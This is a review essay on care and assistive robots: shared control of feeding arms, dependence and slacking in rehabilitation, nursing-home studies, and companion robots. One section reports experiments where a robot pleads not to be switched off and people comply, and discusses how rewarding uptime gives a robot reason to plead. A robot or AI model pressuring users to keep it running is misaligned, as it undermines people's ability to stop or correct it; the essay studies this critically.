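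In *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the model moves the arm to an object, and the system then prompts the user to take over for the grasp or release. The 17 participants, none of them disabled, had to open a drawer and put four objects away. They completed 91% of the work with this system, 96% with a joystick alone and 14% by giving the model spoken orders. They found the shared system significantly less tiring than the joystick, both mentally and physically, and were keener to use it again. But they gave it lower scores for trust and on an item labelled "wanted", which Song and colleagues interpret as a loss of direct agency. Participants in the Florida trial had also noticed giving up control, sixteen years earlier and with a far less capable robot.

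Fu and colleagues compared their own lightly assisting system with SAPS, a plain joystick, and a system that guesses the user's goal and then takes over. The 12 participants came from a university campus and had an average age of 22. Eleven liked the new system best, and one preferred the joystick. The new system was about as fast and successful as the joystick but required less steering. Eight participants ranked SAPS last, and users complained that it "often resisted their inputs". Each team found that its own system did best, so the rankings deserve some caution.

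*Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, March 2026) goes further and proposes implicit control, in which the user gives no explicit commands. It describes two feeding robots. One uses sensors in a pair of glasses to detect chewing and speech, and waits until the user seems ready for another bite. The other monitors the user's face, head and gaze for signs of discomfort, and adjusts how fast the fork approaches and where it stops. Most participants who commented on this said they felt in control. One said, "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions."

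Some users preferred a robot that waited for them to open their mouths, because that was a clear signal. The glasses sometimes failed to detect that a person was still chewing, and some wearers felt they had to stay "unnaturally still". Gupta and colleagues define a sense of control as a user's perception that her behaviour influences the robot. But she could have that perception and still be unable to stop the fork when she wants to. A stroke can also leave a person's face barely moving, which the robot might misclassify as calm. Gupta and colleagues suggest that designers could combine implicit control with an explicit safety override, which seems essential when a fork is near someone's mouth.

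Wang, Song, Gupta and their colleagues tested 71 people in total, two of whom had motor impairments. Non-disabled volunteers can show whether a control scheme is confusing, but they are a poor guide to how much control disabled users want. They compare the robot with their own hands and can do without it after the test, whereas someone who can't feed herself compares it with a carer, or with waiting for one. In the 2019 feeding study, eight people with motor impairments rated the robot 4.75 out of 5 for comfort and 4.5 for independence, compared with 2.88 and 3.25 for their existing arrangements.

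### Why doing less can satisfy less

People have a sense of agency when they feel that they are causing what happens. Someone steering a robot arm gets this feeling from every small movement, rather than just once, as they would by clicking and waiting. *Cyber Human Interaction* suggests that everyone needs to act on the world and to succeed at difficult things, and that steering a robot meets these needs for people who have few other ways to meet them. This fits the Florida trial. It also implies that the most disabled people should value manual control most, but one of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' participants, who was paralysed from the top of the neck, disliked choosing each step. He preferred to give one command and said "I want the robot to decide everything else", though he did want to control the speed.

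Mistakes matter more when the user can't correct them. A woman who steers the arm past a cup can steer it back, but if an automatic arm keeps closing its gripper beside the cup, she may have to start again or call someone. Another participant in the feeding study thought the automatic mode was better for most things, but wanted the robot to ask him what to do after it failed. That seems a good arrangement, since he would do extra work only when it was useful.

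Privacy can count for or against automation. One participant liked the idea of eating alone, without having to talk. A robot can provide this only if it doesn't need a helper beside it. But a robot that infers what its user wants may need a camera on her face throughout the meal, and the recording could reveal her mood as well as her appetite. Someone who dislikes being watched might prefer to press a button for each bite.

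What people want also depends on whether they are eating alone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' participants preferred to give voice commands when they ate alone, but a tablet when they ate with someone. Each spoken command began with "Alexa, ask the robot to", which makes conversation difficult. One participant, however, found the tablet too distracting at a shared meal. The glasses that detect speech might help, because the robot stays still while the user is talking. One user with a motor impairment said the glasses made it possible to talk and eat at the same time.

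### When people prefer more automation

The man who needed 45 minutes to eat one piece of fruit by steering a robot arm has little reason to value the experience. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, a bite took about a minute and a half, and participants with more severe impairments rated the robot significantly more useful than the others did. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) cites earlier evidence that people prefer more help with difficult tasks, even though it leaves them less control. In Song and colleagues' study, the people who were slowest with the joystick gained the most time from assistance.

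Repetition is another reason. If a meal takes 40 bites and each requires three choices, the user has to give 120 commands to eat dinner. She may care about what she eats and whether she can pause, but not about the angle of the fork. Fatigue probably matters too, since she might enjoy steering the arm at breakfast but want it to do everything by evening. Most of these studies tested people in short sessions, so they provide little evidence about how preferences change over a day or a year.

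### Independence as directing one's help

The disability-rights movement has long argued that a person can be independent and still need help with almost everything. Ed Roberts, whom polio had paralysed from the neck down, studied at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1960s with the help of attendants, and in 1972 he and other disabled activists founded the Center for Independent Living in Berkeley. Its supporters wanted disabled people to choose their assistants and tell them what to do. In 1979 the researcher Gerben DeJong wrote that he considered a person who gets dressed in 15 minutes with help and goes to work more independent than one who takes two hours to dress alone and then has to stay at home.

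The United Nations committee that monitors the disability convention took a similar position in 2017, saying that independent living means having choice and control over one's life, not only being able to carry out daily activities by oneself. Independence in this sense is close to autonomy. A woman whose robot makes tea according to her instructions has it, even though she doesn't make the tea herself.

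On this view, designers should judge a feeding robot by whether the user gets the meal she wants, at her own pace, without needing someone else's permission, rather than by how much of the movement she performs. The view doesn't favour full automation either. Some participants in the Florida trial said they liked being in charge of the arm, and an automatic robot they couldn't steer would deprive them of that.

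Users should therefore decide for themselves how to share control with the robot, and be able to change this from one task to the next. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (2016), Gopinath, Jain and Argall let 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust how a robotic arm shared control with them. All 17 settled on an arrangement without first having to express their preferences as a formula. A care robot could start from such a setting and offer a quick way to take over or hand back control. The stop command should work at every setting, and would have to use a movement the person can make reliably, such as a puff of breath. The design guide HRI Value Compass, in *Agency*, likewise reports that people in focus groups repeatedly stressed being able to override or decline a robot's actions.

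If only a carer can set up a robot, the user still has to wait for the carer. One participant in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study said the robot would be useful to him if he could set it up and run it alone, or with very little help. He said an arm that stays on his wheelchair would be "half way there". A simpler way to switch the robot on might increase his independence more than better predictions of which piece of fruit he wants.

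Directing help is also work. A good human assistant learns the routine and needs fewer instructions over time, and a robot could do the same if the user can see and change what it has learned. The user may also want to practise some movements herself, because she enjoys them or is afraid of losing the ability to do them, so she needs a robot that can do less when she asks.

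## Does convenience make users dependent?

A woman who lets a robot arm feed her every day may eventually lose the ability to use a fork. Another user may have been unable to lift a fork for twenty years, so she has no such ability to lose. But both would go hungry if the robot broke down and nobody came to feed them.

### Four kinds of dependence

Suppose a robot cooks for a man, carries his plate to the table and sorts his pills. He could become dependent on it in four ways:

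- He may lose physical ability. If he no longer walks to the kitchen, his legs get weaker. In a 2007 study by Patrick Kortebein and colleagues, healthy older adults lost about a kilogram of lean tissue from their legs during ten days of bed rest, though that is a far more drastic change than having a robot carry the plates.
- He may lose skill or judgement. His hands may be as strong as ever, but he forgets how to make a stew, or stops noticing when a pill is the wrong colour.
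- He may lose confidence. He could still carry a hot pan, but he believes he would drop it.
- He may come to rely on a company. Even if he has lost no ability, he may have given up his home help when the robot arrived, and the company that runs the robot's software can end the service.

One kind of dependence can lead to another, since a man who doubts he can reach the kitchen will walk less and grow weaker. But each kind needs a different response. Exercise may restore his strength, practice may restore his cooking skills, and a few successful attempts may restore his confidence. None of these would help if he had never been able to cook and the robot's company closed.

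In the focus groups that HRI Value Compass describes, people worried that robots would erode skills such as cooking and reasoning. One participant wondered whether users might gain new and possibly better skills in exchange. Directing a robot arm well is a new skill, but it is of little use when the arm fails.

### When dependence does no harm

A short-sighted person may depend on her spectacles all day, and nobody thinks she should practise without them. They help her see, which is what she wants, and they don't make her eyes worse. Any optician can replace them. A wheelchair is similar for someone who can't walk, although it takes longer to replace.

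A feeding robot for a woman with paralysed arms meets most of these conditions. It doesn't take away any ability she has, and it may give her more control over her meals. But it is much harder to replace than spectacles, so her dependence is harmless only as long as she has another way to eat.

People may also be glad to give up something they could still do. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* calls this "autonomous reliance". Some care home residents had willingly given up preparing food, and some said that depending on others made them feel safe. One resident could no longer cope alone and didn't want to. Some of these residents may have adjusted to a loss they couldn't prevent. Still, it would be odd to tell a woman who has cooked for sixty years that she must keep cooking to preserve her skills.

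### People do less when a robot does more

The best measurements of how people respond to a robot's help come from stroke rehabilitation, where robots attach to a patient's arm or leg and help the patient practise moving it. To recover, patients need to make an effort themselves, so a robot that does all the work doesn't help them recover.

Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, tested a rehabilitation robot with 11 people who had long-term arm weakness after a stroke. Each wore a powered frame that supported the weaker arm while they moved a cursor on a screen to follow a target from side to side. The robot used their errors to adjust the force it supplied at each position. By the last movements it was carrying nearly all of the arm's weight, even for people who could lift much of it themselves.

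In another version of the task, the participants relaxed for the first five movements and then started trying. The robot kept lifting almost as much as before. It had learned to support a limp arm, and because the arm stayed on target, the robot had no error from which to learn that the person could now do more.

Wolbrecht and colleagues also tried a version of the robot whose force faded whenever errors were small. It gave the less impaired people less help, and average errors stayed under 2 cm. In an earlier test with nine people who had had strokes and three unimpaired adults, participants contributed significantly more force when the robot's help faded (Wolbrecht, Chan, Le and colleagues, 2007, *Real-Time Computer Modeling of Weakness Following Stroke Optimizes Robotic Assistance*).

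Engineers call this reduction in effort slacking. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* (Reinkensmeyer, 2026) defines it as a slow, automatic reduction in effort when movement errors are small, so a person can slack without deciding to, and perhaps without noticing.

### How a robot takes over

Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, describe the person and the robot with two similar rules. In a simplified form, with each force counted as positive when it opposes the load, the rules are:

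person's next force = f_H × person's last force + g_H × error

robot's next force = f_R × robot's last force + g_R × error

The error is how far the last movement was from the intended one. The gains g_H and g_R determine how strongly the person and the robot respond to it. The forgetting factors f_H and f_R are the fractions of each force that carry over to the next movement, so a lower factor means that the force fades faster. (The full rule for the robot has another term, which depends on the impairment itself.)

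To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose the gains are equal, the person's forgetting factor is 0.8, and the error adds 1 newton to each force at every movement. The person's force loses a fifth of its size each time, so it settles at 5 newtons, where the loss equals the 1 newton added. If the robot's factor is 0.98, its force loses only a fiftieth each time and settles at 50 newtons. The person then supplies 5 of the 55 newtons, or about 9%.

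If the robot's factor is 0.5 instead, its force settles at 2 newtons, and the person supplies 5 of the 7 newtons, or about 71%. The person is equally able and follows the same rule in both cases, so the only difference is how quickly the robot's help fades.

Fading has a drawback, because the forces grow only in response to errors. The error must be nearly eight times as large for the pair to carry the same load with the second robot as with the first. That may be acceptable if the user is reaching for a dot on a screen, but less so if she is holding hot tea.

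Emken and colleagues derive the robot's rule from an objective. At each movement, the robot minimises

½ × error² + ½ × λ × (robot's force)²

where λ is the penalty for helping. If λ is above zero, the robot's forgetting factor comes out lower than the person's, so the robot's force fades faster than hers. This approach is called assistance as needed. Emken and colleagues set λ at 0.1 after running simulations. With smaller values the simulated robot never reduced its help, and with larger ones it allowed large errors. Whoever sets λ therefore decides how hard the user has to work and how many mistakes she makes.

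Researchers tested the approach on ten healthy adults walking on a treadmill. One program simulated an impairment by making a robot push one leg upwards at each step, with a peak force of about 6% of the person's body weight. A second program made the robot help by counteracting some of the push. The help decreased as people learned to resist the push, but it never stopped, partly because the robot kept responding to the normal variation in their steps. After the researchers programmed it to ignore this variation, the help faded to zero.

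For four of the ten participants, Emken and colleagues then set the robot's forgetting factor at 0.90, above the human average of 0.76 from an earlier experiment. The robot eventually cancelled 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push. People who have learned to resist a push normally step wrongly for a while when it suddenly stops. These four largely lacked this after-effect, which suggests they had learned little because the robot had resisted the push for them.

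### Does slacking slow recovery?

Slacking reduces patients' effort during a session, but that doesn't prove it leaves them worse off. The 2008 study by Wolbrecht and colleagues did not test whether gradually reducing the robot's help improved recovery. In their earlier work, a woman who had had a stroke eleven years before trained for eight weeks with a robot that reduced its help in this way, and she could move her arm significantly better afterwards. She might also have improved with a robot that helped her more.

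Reinkensmeyer knows of only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the comparison treatment. One used an early version of the Lokomat, a walking robot, built before its designers had addressed slacking. In the other, a robot moved patients' wrists while the patients stayed passive. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* cites a study by Casadio and Sanguineti in which patients who slacked more recovered less. Patients with less capacity to recover might find it harder to keep up their effort, so the slacking may not have caused the difference.

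People don't always slack when a robot helps them. *Selective control of gait subtasks in robotic gait training* reports that neither stroke survivors nor healthy volunteers started relying on a powered exoskeleton that helped them lift their feet, though the researchers had expected both groups to. The stroke survivors could see on a screen how well they were doing at each step, which may have kept them trying. The healthy volunteers mostly had no such feedback, but they never had the support for more than 50 steps in a row, which may have been too few for them to start relying on it.

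Unlike these machines, a care robot is usually meant to get a task done. If a woman's arm will never recover, there is no reason for a robot that lifts her cup to make her strain. The rehabilitation studies matter most for people who still have an ability and want to keep it. They suggest that a robot programmed only to prevent errors can gradually take over the task, even if nobody wanted it to.

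### Too much help in nursing homes

In 1982, decades before care robots existed, the physician Jerry Avorn and the psychologist Ellen Langer published *Induced disability in nursing home patients*, a trial of excessive help with 72 residents. They randomly assigned the residents to three groups. One group practised a simple jigsaw puzzle with someone who helped them complete it, another did the puzzle themselves with only encouragement, and the third had no practice. When the residents later did a puzzle alone, those who had been helped did worse than those who had only been encouraged.

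The paper's title suggests that being helped made able people disabled, but the encouraged group had also had more practice at doing puzzles alone, so the difference may partly reflect what the helped group never learned. Doing a jigsaw is also very different from getting dressed, and the trial was short. Still, it shows that well-meant help can leave people less able to do a task than encouragement would.

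Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, tested whether more choice would benefit residents of a Connecticut nursing home. The administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves. They could choose a plant to look after and which night to watch a film. She told residents on another floor that the staff were responsible for them. These residents also received plants, but the nurses watered them, and the staff chose the film night. Three weeks later, ratings showed that 93% of the first group had improved overall, whereas 71% of the second had become more debilitated.

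These numbers are surprising for a talk and a house plant. Langer and Rodin randomly assigned treatments to whole floors rather than to individual residents, so a kinder nurse or a livelier group of friends on one floor could explain some of the difference. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* lists only 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51%.

The follow-up 18 months later became even better known, because 7 of the 47 residents with more choice had died, compared with 13 of 44 in the other group. Green (2014), a psychologist, recalculated the result on a mailing list and got a chi-square value of 2.84, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. The journal had published a correction in 1978, but many people who cite the experiment don't mention it. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* still calls the experiment classic. It also cites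 a later study in which adverse health events fell after a nursing home became more homelike and let residents direct more of their routine. The original experiment is weak evidence that more choice keeps residents alive, though more choice may well be good for them.

Richard Schulz published a similar experiment in 1976, with 40 residents of a retirement home. He divided them into four groups of ten, and students visited three of the groups for about two months. One group decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted. Another couldn't decide but knew when to expect them, and a third received visits at random. The residents who could control or predict the visits did better than the others.

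Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up the residents two to three and a half years after the visits stopped. The two groups that had benefited had declined sharply, while the others had stayed fairly stable. Each group had only ten people, so a few illnesses could have changed the result. If the finding is right, taking away a source of control can do more harm than never offering it, which is a worry for any research project that lends people a robot for six months and then collects it.

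The psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues observed that nursing-home staff tended to attend to residents who behaved dependently, for example by waiting to be dressed, and to ignore those who did things for themselves. A resident who buttoned her own cardigan might spend the morning alone, while a neighbour who waited got help and a conversation. Observation alone can't prove that the staff made anyone dependent, because frail residents also need more help. But when Baltes's team trained staff to encourage independence, residents did more for themselves.

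Baltes saw dependence as more than a loss, because asking for help can be a sensible way to get company or to save energy for something better. A robot that comes only when its user fails at something would make failing a way to get company. If the user mainly wants company, a visit that doesn't depend on needing help would serve them better than a lesson in doing up buttons.

### Deskilled doctors

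People can lose a skill without being old or ill. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The software highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

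Before the doctors used AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. One explanation is that the doctors had got used to waiting for the software to mark a suspicious spot and searched less carefully when it was off.

This was an observational study, and the patients in the two periods were different people. The centres also carried out many more colonoscopies after introducing AI, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Even if AI caused the whole decline, three months of data can't show whether the doctors' skill would return with practice.

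Carers may be more at risk of dependence than users. A night nurse who relies on a bed sensor may get worse at noticing that a resident is restless, and a daughter who lets a robot manage her father's pills may no longer know what he takes. Users can then suffer because their carers have lost skills.

### What long-term studies of care robots show

Direct evidence about care robots is scarce. No study seems to have followed people with a care robot for years, compared them with similar people without one, and measured who lost more ability. The experiments with robot arms for disabled users lasted from about an hour to a few weeks. Nobody has tested the warning that someone like Marie could lose the ability to walk because a robot fetches her water.

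A proper study would need a comparison group, because many users have conditions that get worse anyway. If a man with Parkinson's disease walks more slowly after a year with a robot, the robot may not be the cause. Researchers would also have to test him without the robot, since good performance with it could hide a decline. And they would need to ask what he had tried to do for himself, because someone who has lost confidence may pass a walking test in a clinic but never walk to the kitchen at home.

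A robot could also make its user less dependent. The robot Robbie prompts Brian Marquis to exercise and wash, so he may do more for himself than he would without it. A robot that carries the shopping might let a woman walk to the shop again. The same hardware could strengthen or weaken its user, depending on whether it fetches things so that she can stay in her chair or carries them so that she can go out.

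### When the company closes

In December 2024 the Californian company Embodied announced that it was closing because a funding round had fallen through. It made Moxie, a robot that cost about $800 and talked with children to help them practise social and emotional skills. Moxie's conversation depended on the company's online services, so the robot would soon stop working. The company later released OpenMoxie, software that let owners with some technical ability run the robot through a computer at home.

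Moxie was made for children, some of whom were very fond of it. Losing it may distress a child, but the child can still eat and get out of bed. The consequences would be much worse for someone who needed a robot to lift him. A home-care agency can close too, but another agency's carers already know how to help a person out of bed. Robots are harder to replace because a new one might not fit the bathroom or recognise the person's speech.

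Even a company that stays in business can cause trouble for users by raising the price of a subscription, ending support for an old model, or releasing an update that changes how the robot behaves. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) treat the end of a robot's life as a stage that designers should plan for, alongside data collection and evaluation. That is particularly sensible for a robot that adapts to its user. A man who has spent two years teaching a robot how he likes to be turned in bed loses that work when he loses the robot, unless he can transfer the settings to another one.

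Some precautions are fairly simple. A maker can design the robot so that lifting, feeding and calling for help work without an internet connection, even if conversation doesn't. It can promise notice before ending the service, and deposit its software with a third party who will release it if the company fails. But powerful computers in the robot cost money, and released software is little use to someone with no one to install it. The safest precaution is to keep a person available who knows how to do the robot's work, but many buyers hope to avoid that expense.

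### Helping less

Rehabilitation methods suggest that a care robot could reduce its help as its user improves. Adjusting help in response to the user's errors is better than reducing it on a fixed timetable, because many users will have bad days or get worse. Wolbrecht and colleagues built a robot that increased its help when errors grew and responded quickly enough to allow for fatigue. Engineers are still refining this approach, for example in the 2026 paper *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation*.

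Wolbrecht and colleagues also made sure their robot would complete the movement for people who didn't try. They asked a few volunteers to stay passive and made the help fade faster and faster until the robot could no longer bring the arm to the target. They then used the fastest rate at which it still could, so people still had a reason to try. A feeding robot could likewise let its user do part of the work and still feed her if she didn't.

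Fading assistance works less well when errors are hard to measure or too dangerous to allow. A robot can measure how far a hand is from a cup more easily than it can judge whether someone has planned a decent meal. Emken and colleagues think assistance as needed suits tasks where large errors are dangerous or discouraging, because it keeps errors small while people learn. When errors are harmless, they suggest that a robot might even enlarge them, since this can speed up learning. That might suit a throwing game, but few people would want a robot to enlarge their errors while they pour tea.

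A robot can also prompt before it acts. It might remind a woman that her cardigan is on the chair, then tell her which sleeve to start with, and help with the buttons only if she is stuck. If she needs 12 minutes to dress with prompts and 4 when the robot dresses her (the numbers are invented), prompting adds 8 minutes a day, or about 49 hours a year. She may think the extra time is worthwhile if it means she can dress herself on holiday, or she may prefer to spend it in the garden.

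Reminders can also create dependence. A man who always waits for the robot to mention his medicine may stop remembering it himself, even though he needs no help taking the pills. The robot could wait a little longer each week before reminding him, but missing a dose of some medicines is a serious error. For those medicines, it is probably better to accept that he depends on reminders and make sure he has a second source.

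Robots that talk can foster a different kind of dependence, for example by reassuring someone so often that she no longer trusts her own decisions. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, tried to build a text-based assistant that gives "support without dependency". The program writes several possible replies and picks the one with the highest score:

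score = autonomy − dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

Here autonomy means how much a reply supports the user's own choices, and dependency means the risk that the reply will make her rely on the assistant. Manir and Oates trained other language models to estimate all four quantities.

On 200 test conversations, the average score rose from 0.16 to 0.41. But estimated dependency fell only from 2.327 to 2.301, which accounts for about a tenth of the improvement, while less coercive replies account for about four fifths. The conversations were synthetic, and the one person who compared replies from the two systems preferred the new ones in 14 of 24 cases, not much better than chance.

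The dependency score also rates the wording of a reply, not its effect on the reader. "You could ring your sister about this" might score well, but a woman who follows the advice may still ask the assistant's permission for everything the next day. An assistant that withholds reassurance to improve its score could also be unkind to someone who needs it. To find out whether an assistant makes people dependent, researchers would have to follow its users for months and see how they managed when it was switched off.

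Since every remedy involves some effort, discomfort or time for the user, she should have a large say in which abilities are worth keeping. She might want to keep pouring her own tea but let the robot do up her buttons. A therapist can tell her which losses would be hard to reverse, and that giving up walking is likely to affect far more of her life than giving up buttons. The robot could then gradually reduce its help with the tea, do the buttons right away, and ask her every few months whether she still wants this arrangement.

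## What happens when the robot seems to need its user?

A robot that helps less leaves its user more to do. Some designers go further and make the robot ask for attention or help, so that the user does some of the caring.

Paro, a robot baby seal from Japan, moves and makes seal-like noises when someone strokes it. Its charger looks like a baby's dummy and plugs into its mouth, so charging it looks like feeding it. LOVOT, a wheeled robot just under knee height, follows people around for pats and hugs and responds with baby-like noises, according to The Straits Times' *Robots to mingle with seniors at care centres in Singapore* (2026).

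Paro needs electricity to work, but it works just as well if nobody ever strokes it. It seems to need affection only because its designers made it seem so.

### Why being needed might help

Someone who receives help all day may have few chances to give any. *Mutual Care* (Lammer, Huber and colleagues, 2014) argues that this is partly why older people find help hard to accept, since most people feel they should repay a favour. In self-help groups, members who both give and receive help tend to benefit more than those who only receive it. Helping can also make a person more confident that she can manage things herself. In TU Eindhoven's *The dilemmas of a care robot in the home*, the philosopher Lambèr Royakkers says that people whom robots feed and lift may start to feel like objects, and that a robot that sometimes asked for help could make them feel important.

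The comparison with self-help groups is imperfect because members of such groups help people who benefit from it, while a robot doesn't benefit from being helped. *The Mutual Care Robot*, a description by FORTH, a Greek research foundation that worked on the robot Hobbit, compares the relationship to a bond with a pet. This comparison has the same problem, since a pet can be hungry and benefits from being fed.

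A request for help can still be useful if it keeps the user active. Lammer and colleagues imagine a robot that finds a woman's keys in the kitchen but can't reach them, and suggests they go there together. She doesn't have to search for them, but she still gets up and walks. A robot could also tell her her flowers look dry, explain that it can't handle water safely, and go with her while she waters them.

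### Helping Hobbit

Hobbit is a wheeled robot with one arm and a touchscreen. Lammer and colleagues tested it with 49 people aged 70 or over in Austria, Greece and Sweden. Each participant gave it a series of tasks in a room furnished as a living room. A technician steered it by remote control, but it recognised and grasped objects by itself.

In the most important task, Hobbit went to look for an object and came back without it. With 24 participants, it only reported that it had failed. It asked the other 25 for help, and when they told it where to look, it fetched the object, thanked them and offered some entertainment in return. Most went along with this happily. When the researchers asked why they had helped, one participant said they wanted the robot to succeed, and another said they wanted the object.

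The people whom Hobbit asked for help were more likely to report that they and the robot had supported each other in that task. They also found the robot easier to use. But Hobbit eventually succeeded for them and failed for the others, which may be why they liked it better. They even rated the size of the text on its screen higher, though nothing suggests that the text was larger. The two groups may also have differed from the start. In an earlier task, before Hobbit had asked anyone for help, the group it never asked reported significantly more mutual support.

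The project later lent Hobbit to 18 older people who lived alone, for three weeks each. They did not regard the relationship as mutual, and their attachment to the robot weakened over time, mainly because of technical problems. They most valued its ability to pick things up from the floor, but this worked without difficulty on only 18% of days. People may enjoy being needed when a robot occasionally asks for help, but repeated failures mostly create extra work for them.

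### Do companion robots reduce loneliness?

The Singapore University of Social Sciences and AWWA, a social service agency, studied the LOVOT robot at AWWA's centres between July 2024 and March 2026, in partnership with the charity Temasek Foundation. In the study, 105 older people, slightly more than half of whom had dementia, and 66 children with high support needs each took part for 12 weeks. The partners' announcement, published by Temasek Foundation as *First-of-its-kind Singapore study shows AI social robots improve well-being across generations*, reports that the older people became happier and had a better quality of life, and that carers had to prompt and supervise participants less.

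These results are hard to assess because the announcement mentions no comparison group and gives neither the size of the improvements nor the names of the questionnaires. Twelve weeks of organised activities with attentive staff might have cheered people up without a robot. The partners also list greater acceptance of technology among the benefits for older people, though this more obviously benefits those who sell robots. The robot's maker, Groove X, is not among the partners, but the partners ran and paid for the project and naturally hoped it would succeed.

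The same university began another study in February 2026 with PCF Sparkle Care, an eldercare agency that had bought several LOVOTs for about 14,000 Singapore dollars each. The university planned to follow around 70 people at four centres for about six months. The Straits Times reports that in an informal trial the year before, the agency's chief operating officer noticed that some people who never talked began to talk or sing to the robots. SUSS's *Social robot as companion for older adults* describes the university's earlier qualitative study of LOVOT with single older adults. A qualitative study can show what people enjoy about a robot but not how much difference the robot makes.

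In 2017 Wendy Moyle and colleagues published a stricter test of Paro, a trial with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned each home to Paro, the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, or usual care. Residents with a seal had 15 minutes alone with it three times a week for ten weeks. They looked at and talked to the working robot more than the switched-off one. Paro improved mood and reduced agitation more than usual care did, at least according to the video recordings, but no more than the switched-off seal did. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having something soft to hold.

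Reviews that combine several trials have reached different conclusions. In 2019 Lihui Pu and colleagues reviewed 11 randomised trials of social robots for older people. The robots seemed to help with anxiety, agitation and quality of life, but the combined effects were not statistically significant. A 2024 review by Hsin-Yen Yen and colleagues, which covered residents of long-term care, found significant reductions in depression and loneliness. Most of the trials were small and short, and the participants always knew whether they had a robot.

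Claims by makers and distributors tend to be much stronger. In 2023 New York State's Office for the Aging, which gives the talking tabletop robot ElliQ to older residents, announced a 95% reduction in loneliness among its users. The figure came from users' own reports, and people who disliked the robot may already have stopped using it. The trials of Paro give no reason to expect an effect nearly that large.

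### A robot that asks to stay on

A robot that seems to need its user may be harder to switch off. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues tested this in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018). Their 85 participants were nearly all students, with an average age of 23. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly chose the robot's replies from a script. Nao joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with others.

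The experimenter then told each participant over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For 43 of them, chosen at random, Nao objected: "No! Please do not switch me off!" It also said it was scared of the dark. Thirteen of these 43 left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no objection. Those who tried to switch it off hesitated for an average of 10 seconds after an objection and under 5 seconds without one.

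Nao's earlier friendliness made no significant difference to whether people left it on. People hesitated longest, for about 14 seconds, when a robot that had kept strictly to its task suddenly pleaded. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the outburst clashed with the impression people had formed. Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. But Nao had no will in the matter and was reciting a line that someone had written, unlike an agent that works out that it can't fetch the coffee if it is shut down.

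Later research has had similar results, though no one seems to have repeated the experiment with older people who depend on a robot. In a 2024 study by Őrsi and colleagues, a robot asked to stay on, against the experimenter's instructions, and a third of participants did as the robot asked. According to the summary of this research in *It was Tragic* (2025), people with positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to comply. That paper's own participants interpreted even a robot's standard shutdown very negatively.

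Leaving Nao on did no harm, so these experiments don't show that people would obey a robot that was hurting them. But taking ten seconds to switch off a robot could be dangerous if its arm is pressing on someone's chest. A user who lives with a robot for years may also feel sorrier for it than a student who met it ten minutes ago. Someone with dementia might stay up at night because she thinks the robot is afraid of the dark, or refuse to let a technician take it away for repair.

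Pleading also makes the user's decisions less informative. In the earlier example, asking the user before throwing out her papers was worth 9 points. If the robot pleads to be allowed to finish, and she gives in three times out of ten when she should have refused, asking is worth 8.4 points. A robot whose only goal was to do what its user wanted would therefore have a reason not to plead. Scoring the robot on how long it stayed on would instead give it a reason to plead.

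Designers who want to fix this can simply have the robot shut down without comment, or just confirm that it has stopped. Hobbit's engineers concluded from its home trials that the robot also needed a separate button to cancel whatever it was doing, preferably one that worked from a distance as well. A user who felt bad about switching the robot off might be less reluctant to cancel a task.

### Is an apparent need a deception?

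The Sparrows objected that robot companions deceive people into thinking someone cares about them. A robot that seems to need its user raises the same problem, and also puts pressure on the user to act. A woman who believes her robot loves her may simply be pleased, but if she believes it is lonely, she may stay home to keep it company. In a 2002 paper on robot pets, Robert Sparrow argued that people also have a duty to see the world as it is, so enjoying such an illusion is a moral failing even when it makes them happy.

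The Sparrows accepted that people can enjoy a robot's company while knowing it is a machine. But someone with dementia may know in the morning that a robot seal is a machine and worry in the afternoon about feeding it. In 2021 Amanda and Noel Sharkey argued that a robot can be deceptive even if its makers never meant to deceive anyone. They said that what matters is whether people come to believe something false and whether it harms them.

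In 2020 the philosopher John Danaher offered a different defence, arguing that a robot that appears to have feelings it lacks isn't really deceiving anyone, because people should go by its consistent behaviour. He thinks it is much worse for a robot to conceal an ability it has, such as recording. This second claim is more convincing than the first, which is hard to accept when the behaviour is a scripted plea, because the script is a better guide than the plea to what is going on inside the robot.

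Choo Poh Choo, an 80-year-old with dementia who attends one of the Singapore centres, told The Straits Times that with LOVOT she didn't have to worry about her words being repeated to others. But the researchers planned to collect data partly through cameras built into the robots. The cameras may not record what she says, and nothing suggests that anyone meant to mislead her. Still, her mistake, if it is one, could matter more to her than a mistaken belief that the robot likes hugs. (She also said that she still preferred the company of the other people at the centre.)

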